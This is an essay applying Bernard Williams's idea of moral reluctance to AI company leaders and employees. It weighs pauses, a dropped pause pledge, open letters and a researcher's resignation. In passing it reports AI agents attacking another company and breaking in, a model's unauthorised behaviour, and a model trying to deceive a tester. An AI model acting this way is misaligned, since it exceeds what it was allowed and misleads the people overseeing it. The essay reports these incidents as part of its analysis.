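If voicing fear attracts investors, recruits and sympathetic regulators, it is as weak a sign of reluctance in a chief executive as voicing unease is in a politician. This is true even if Amodei and Altman are sincere. The benefits of voicing fear don't make their warnings about AI any less likely to be true.

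### Which of these acts bear on the criterion?

A company's pause after a serious accident is only weak evidence that its leader is reluctant. Suppose that 90% of reluctant leaders and 75% of untroubled ones would pause training after their agents had attacked another company. An observer who initially thought a leader was 50% likely to be reluctant should raise that estimate only to about 55% after seeing the pause. OpenAI's pauses in August and September followed serious accidents, and Meta's delay probably did too, since KTVU reported that the Muse break-in happened in early August.

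A leader's restraint is better evidence of reluctance when nothing has forced it. As an invented example, if 30% of reluctant leaders would hold back unforced but only 10% of untroubled ones would, seeing a leader do so should raise the chance that he is reluctant from 50% to 75%. If 20% of untroubled leaders would do it, because it also brought good publicity, the chance would rise only to 60%. Anthropic's November delay therefore deserves more weight than an emergency pause. Amodei says that no security incident or credible concern about one prompted it, and it came when Anthropic had new shareholders to please. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes his claim that six weeks is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

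The delay still has other explanations. Much of the extra time went into protecting the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Their theft would hurt Anthropic's business as well as public safety. Several prominent safety researchers had also broken with the company, and Nolan reports that days before the IPO, a coalition had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Amodei may have wanted to win some of these people back.

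The delay is also a fairly small sacrifice. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continued and would recover part of the lost time. METR, a nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's internal data, estimated in early November that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, the company would make as much progress in a year with six weeks lost as in about 92 weeks at the old pace. Most of METR's evidence must predate the delay, so it can indicate how fast the company was progressing but can't show that the slowdown failed.

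Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help to build its successor, but Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own. This could be a sign that he cares less about the risk than he says. He could also care a great deal but worry that Anthropic would fall behind its competitors if it alone waited longer, which would not happen if the law bound every company. He says that Anthropic may lengthen the period over time.

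OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is also some evidence of moral reluctance, because the company gave up a planned release. However, the model's unauthorised behaviour worried OpenAI's researchers, and even a company with no scruples might refuse to sell a product that could attack its customers' systems. Anthropic's earlier delay of the first Claude is less open to suspicion, since the company had no reputation to protect and could not have known how useful the story would become. But nearly all the evidence for its motives comes from Amodei, who now tells the story to explain why people should trust the company.

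Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause is evidence against reluctance. Such a pledge is informative mainly because it covers times when pausing would hurt the company, such as when rivals are close behind, and Anthropic removed it for those times. Announcing the change was better than quietly ignoring the pledge, but people who had joined or praised the company because of the pledge could still justly complain. A reluctant leader might have done the same if he was convinced that less careful companies would otherwise take the lead. To tell whether Anthropic's leader was reluctant, we would need to know whether he accepted that those people had a complaint and how hard he had looked for a way to keep the pledge.

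Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't. That seems fair, and it would fit either a moderately reluctant leader or a calculating one who values his reputation. Directors, investors, lawyers and senior researchers, as well as the chief executive, also influence whether a company releases a model, so he may get the credit for a delay he argued against. Outsiders also don't see the proposals he rejected in private, which could be the best evidence in his favour.

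Disagreement over whether building frontier models is necessary makes a leader's record even harder to judge. Someone who agrees with Coxon would count each new frontier model as an unnecessary wrong, so a leader who delayed one for six weeks would only have committed the wrong later. Someone who agrees with Amodei that careful companies must stay near the front might think the delay was itself a mistake, since reluctant people sometimes fail to do what is necessary. The two could agree on every fact about the leader's conduct and still disagree about how many unnecessary wrongs he had committed, which is what the criterion is supposed to predict.

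Both companies have promised to stop if they have to. Amodei says that if Anthropic came to believe it couldn't build AI safely, "we would stop". In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control. These are the most important promises either company has made, but neither company has yet had to give anything up to keep them. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks he would recognize the moment to stop, or act on it. A leader deciding whether that moment had come would be judging his own life's work, with a fortune at stake and rivals close behind. Anthropic's earlier pledge to pause was also meant for such a moment.

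## Do AI companies keep reluctant staff and listen to them?

A leader deciding whether to stop will mostly hear objections from people who joined his company, stayed there and rose far enough to reach him. Williams thinks questions about character lead to questions about systems. He asks what sort of system we want, what disposition we want in the people who act within it, and which dispositions the system will "require or favour". He wants a political system that makes politics less likely to attract only people who mind disagreeable acts too little.

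He calls this a vast, old and largely empirical question, and only sketches four features of a political system that bear on it: publicity, relations between politicians, recruitment, and the bottleneck below the top jobs. AI companies have versions of all four.

### What does an AI company select for?

Williams sees no reason to think that public scrutiny always makes governments more honest, since it also encourages hypocrisy. In an AI company, the effect of scrutiny depends largely on who provides the information. When a company announces a delay, it chooses what to disclose. Its staff may know about warnings that nobody acted on, and they can make these public. But a company that fears leaks may tell fewer people about its problems, which gives reluctant employees fewer chances to object.

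Williams also questions the belief that politicians should deal with one another only as their jobs require. He writes that what they have in common affects "what courses of action are even discussible". AI researchers also have much in common, and a New York Times article in The Irish Times describes staff at the leading companies discussing the risks in encrypted chats and at private dinners. It also reports that the companies feared that agreeing to pause together would cause antitrust trouble. So researchers could privately discuss a joint slowdown that their employers had a legal reason not to agree to.

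Williams observes that systems in which power changes hands irregularly tend to select for ruthless people. At an AI company, selection starts before hiring, when people decide whether to apply. Someone who thinks nobody should build frontier models won't apply to build them, so the company never considers some of the most reluctant people. A reputation for caution can attract reluctant people, however. According to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, Jacob Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic earlier in 2026 partly because Anthropic had a reputation for putting safety first.

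The bottleneck matters because getting to the top usually takes a kind of ambition that doesn't always go with good judgment. Williams wants people without the "elbow-power" for the top jobs to be able to have honourable and successful careers just below them. This depends partly on how prestigious those lower jobs are. The British politician R. A. Butler held almost every great office except prime minister, and when he retired, some people suggested his career had been a failure.

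AI companies seem to put little stress on rank, at least in job titles. Nicholas Joseph leads pretraining at Anthropic, but he signed a public letter in July 2026 as "Member of Technical Staff", as did dozens of his colleagues. Some kinds of work may still carry more prestige than others. *Les chercheurs en IA mettent en garde les entreprises*, a Reuters report by Deepa Seetharaman, describes video testimonies in which current and former AI researchers said that the companies valued people who built new models more than people who urged caution.

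If that affects promotions, it could greatly reduce the share of reluctant people in senior roles. Suppose that 30 of 100 researchers are reluctant, and that they are half as likely as their colleagues to get each of two promotions. Even if nobody resigns, reluctant people would make up only about 18% of managers and 10% of executives. The chief executive could then sincerely report that hardly any senior colleagues had objected to a plan.

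### From 13 signatures to more than 1,300

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter that listed human extinction among the possible risks of AI. The Hill reported that six of them signed anonymously. The signatories complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be ignoring them. They asked the companies not to require agreements that bar staff from criticizing them over risks, and to support a culture of open criticism.

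The letter that Joseph signed, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July 2026, soon after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. It had 1,134 signatures that day and more than 1,300 by early September, according to Fortune (2026). That is about a hundred times as many as the 2024 letter had, but the two are hard to compare because the new one asked much less of the signatories' employers. The new letter called on the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. It didn't ask any company to slow down at the time, as Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. She quotes Peter Wildeford, the head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories and said they didn't want a pause.

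Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the letter, and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Employees of either company could therefore sign without defying their employer, so their signatures are little evidence of how reluctant they are. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories were anonymous, according to akrolsmir's (2026) copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier*. Some may just have valued their privacy, but it would be worrying if nearly a quarter thought it risky to put their names to a letter that their own chief scientist or chief executive had signed.

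Anthropic's employees provided 533 of those signatures, OpenAI's 330, Google's 191 and Meta's 62. This might mean that Anthropic attracts more reluctant people, as its reputation suggests, or that people sign more readily when their chief executive has signed. The counts are also hard to compare because the companies differ greatly in size, and Google and Meta employ many people who don't work on frontier AI.

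Most of the 70 signatories who added comments expressed unease about the industry or the race with China. Swante Scholz of Google worried that Google itself was making a catastrophe more likely, which is closer to the disquiet Williams describes. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called it "insane and suicidal" to build things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them. Her colleague Jeremy Hadfield didn't think the pace was dangerous yet, but said he had seen how it pressured companies to cut corners on safety.

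### Coxon's resignation

Coxon signed the letter in July and resigned on 8 September. He was 27 and had done pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon was leaving the industry. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake. He also thought that researchers who saw the dangers carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

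Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, relaying Coxon's interview with the *Wall Street Journal*, adds that he had found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere. But he had concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that surpassed people at most tasks unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down. This makes his resignation more troubling for Anthropic than a complaint about hypocrisy, which the company could have addressed by reforming.

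He described his decision as "mostly a gradual emotional thing and eventually it kind of snapped". This is a little like the habit Williams describes, since a feeling built up over many occasions and finally changed what he did. He also gave up his career in a booming industry instead of moving to a rival. That sacrifice is better evidence of reluctance than a signature, though he made it after three years of helping to build the models.

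Coxon also said that many executives and senior researchers chose their words to sound sensible in the press but told him privately that they were afraid. If so, some of them understate their discomfort, while critics who call the fear marketing suspect them of exaggerating it. Coxon is the only source for this, but he had left the industry and no longer had its products to sell.

### Speaking inside and outside the company

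According to The Irish Times, one Anthropic employee responded to Coxon's posts in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." Another wrote that he had taken the group chat public, and called that a good thing. Anthropic's staff could apparently voice moral doubts to one another, which a cabinet of hardened politicians might not allow. But those doubts protect nobody unless they reach the people who decide whether to train a model.

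Six people told the reporters that, after Coxon left, AI workers were urging executives to pause development until it had proper safeguards. Several researchers who had signed the July letter also spoke out under their own names. Julie Steele of OpenAI said that the companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) at Anthropic, went further while keeping his job. Stanciuc quotes him as saying that Coxon was correct, that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, and that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", though he also said he believed Anthropic was trying its best. His admission is fairly credible because it concerns his own field and could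 embarrass his employer.

The videos Seetharaman describes came from a project by Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit that wanted to reach people who don't follow these arguments on social media. The researchers said their fear was sincere and not a marketing strategy. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the risk of extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high", as The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* also reports. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, compared the companies' race to running blindfolded.

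These testimonies show that some insiders are worried enough to say so on camera, but not how many others are worried. A nonprofit that campaigns about AI risk will mostly hear from people who share its concerns. People who urge caution may also notice when a company overlooks them, but not when it overlooks a colleague who wants to go faster. Their claim about whom the companies value would be easier to judge if the companies published promotion rates for safety and model-building teams.

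Fortune reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response to the growing concern, though they were also investigating break-ins by their own models and reportedly working on more powerful ones. Amodei published his first essay on slowing down four days after Coxon resigned, but he had signed the July letter, so he may have been planning the essay already. He could equally have been responding to his staff or to bad publicity, since the timing fits both.

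### Deciding and going along

Most of these employees don't decide whether their company builds its next model. Williams limits his discussion to politicians who originate decisions, alone or jointly, and leaves aside those who only go along with them. He thinks the more interesting question about the second group concerns people who disagree with a measure but stay in a position that identifies them with it. The reluctance criterion therefore applies directly to a chief executive, but only partly to his staff.

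The same employee can belong to both groups. A researcher who runs safety tests may have no say in when a model comes out, but she decides which tests to run and how frankly to describe the results. If she writes "some concerns remain" when she means that the model tried to deceive her, she originates a misleading statement. Joseph has more influence than most because he runs pretraining. He acquiesces in the company's overall strategy but helps originate much of what it does. In his comment on the July letter, he wrote that a rapid acceleration in capabilities might be dangerous for society and that being able to slow down seemed prudent.

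People who acquiesce can easily defend it by saying that they can do more good from inside. Williams remarks that this argument has "kept many queasy people tied to many appalling ventures for remarkably long periods". The argument is sometimes right, but an employee can nearly always make it, because however little she has achieved so far, she can believe that she will have more influence after her next promotion. Her unease may even encourage her to stay, if she takes it as a sign that the company needs people like her.

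An employee who stays at an AI company because she expects to stop some harmful decisions could test that reasoning by counting how many she stops. Suppose she expects to stop one in every 20 that she objects to. If she is right, she has about a 79% chance of having stopped at least one after 30 objections, and 95% after 60. If she has stopped none after 60, her estimate was probably too high. Writing the estimate down when she joins would help, since she could otherwise lower it each year to fit what had happened.

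An alignment researcher's colleagues may find it hard to judge why she stays at her company, and she may too. Williams says that a career politician has to think about resigning as part of a whole life in politics, which can look like mere attention to his career. The researcher's position is similar. She may stay because she has given ten years to the problem and the most important models are at her company, or because the job is prestigious and well paid, and her colleagues can't tell which from the fact that she stays.

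### Who is left after three years?

Resignations can lower the share of reluctant people in a company, as in the earlier example of a parliament. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 staff are reluctant, and each year 20% of them and 5% of the others leave. If the company hires nobody, about 15 reluctant people and 60 others remain after three years, so the reluctant share falls from 30% to about 20%.

Real companies do hire, and the outcome depends on how many people they take on and whom they choose.

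| Hiring policy | Share of hires who are reluctant | Reluctant share of staff after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Hires nobody | – | 20% |
| Replaces everyone who leaves | 30% | 22% |
| Doubles its staff every year | 30% | 27% |
| Replaces everyone who leaves | 63% | 30% |

If the company kept replacing the leavers with a similar mix of people, the reluctant share would fall more slowly and eventually settle at just under 10%. To hold the share at 30%, almost two-thirds of its recruits would have to be reluctant. The share falls less in a company that grows very fast, because newcomers soon outnumber the earlier staff, so recruitment affects the share more than resignations do.

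A modest fall in the share of reluctant staff could change what people are willing to say, because someone who objects alone may soon stop objecting. Suppose that eight people, drawn at random from the staff, meet to decide whether to release a model. If 30% of the staff are reluctant, the group has a 74% chance of including at least two reluctant people. That chance falls to 50% if the share is 20%, and to 19% if it is 10%.

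The leaving rates are invented, and nobody seems to have published real ones. Reporter.gr describes Coxon as one of the first employees to leave Anthropic over safety, though a safety researcher had left earlier in the year to pursue poetry, warning that the world was in peril. Several researchers had left OpenAI and other companies over similar concerns. Others may have left without saying so publicly, so public resignations probably undercount the reluctant people who leave.

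The example also assumes that nobody's character changes. People can lose their reluctance on the job, which would make the decline steeper, but they can also gain it. Coxon became more worried the longer he worked in the industry, and The Irish Times describes alarm spreading among researchers after the attack on Hugging Face. A frightening accident might increase the number of reluctant people much faster than recruiting could.

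### What can leavers and stayers achieve?

Coxon admitted that his leaving would not slow the race by itself, but it drew attention. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, called the outpouring of concern from AI workers a wake-up call for Congress. Senators from both sides, including Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley, called for investigations. The July attack had already worried many politicians, so Coxon's resignation doesn't fully explain their response. Later resignations will probably attract less attention, unless the person who leaves is more senior or reveals something new.

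Williams explains that some effects of a resignation like this depend on what people take it to mean, and they will take it less seriously if they think the person was only calculating its effects. If Coxon had seemed to be quitting as a publicity tactic, his colleagues might have ignored him. A researcher who wants to do the most good by resigning therefore can't treat it purely as a tactic.

What a company loses when someone resigns depends on that person's job. Anthropic can presumably find another pretraining researcher, and Coxon doesn't seem to have had the power to stop a model's release. If someone who could delay a release resigned and was replaced by a less troubled person, the company might become more dangerous, even if the resignation made the news. Someone with that power would have more reason to stay than Coxon had, provided they had used it at least once.

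Staying can also give people more influence if they act together. One engineer who refuses to work on a training run will cause little delay, but 50 might stop it. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff two days after Coxon resigned. It aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments, and she encouraged those who stayed to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". Such a group would have been useful in February, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

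Employees can also report a danger without resigning, and the law now gives some of them more protection than they had in 2024. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers. The largest developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report inside the company.

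The act protects employees whose work is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so a pretraining researcher like Coxon might not qualify. It also doesn't cover posts on social media. Legal rights help only people who know about and trust them. The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative* describes an organisation that surveyed employees of frontier companies about what deters them from coming forward, so that it could have help ready before they needed it.

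These protections suit someone who has found a hidden danger or a broken rule. Much of what troubled Coxon was already public, and much of it may have been legal. An employee who thinks her company is moving too fast may have nothing to report except an objection her managers have already heard.
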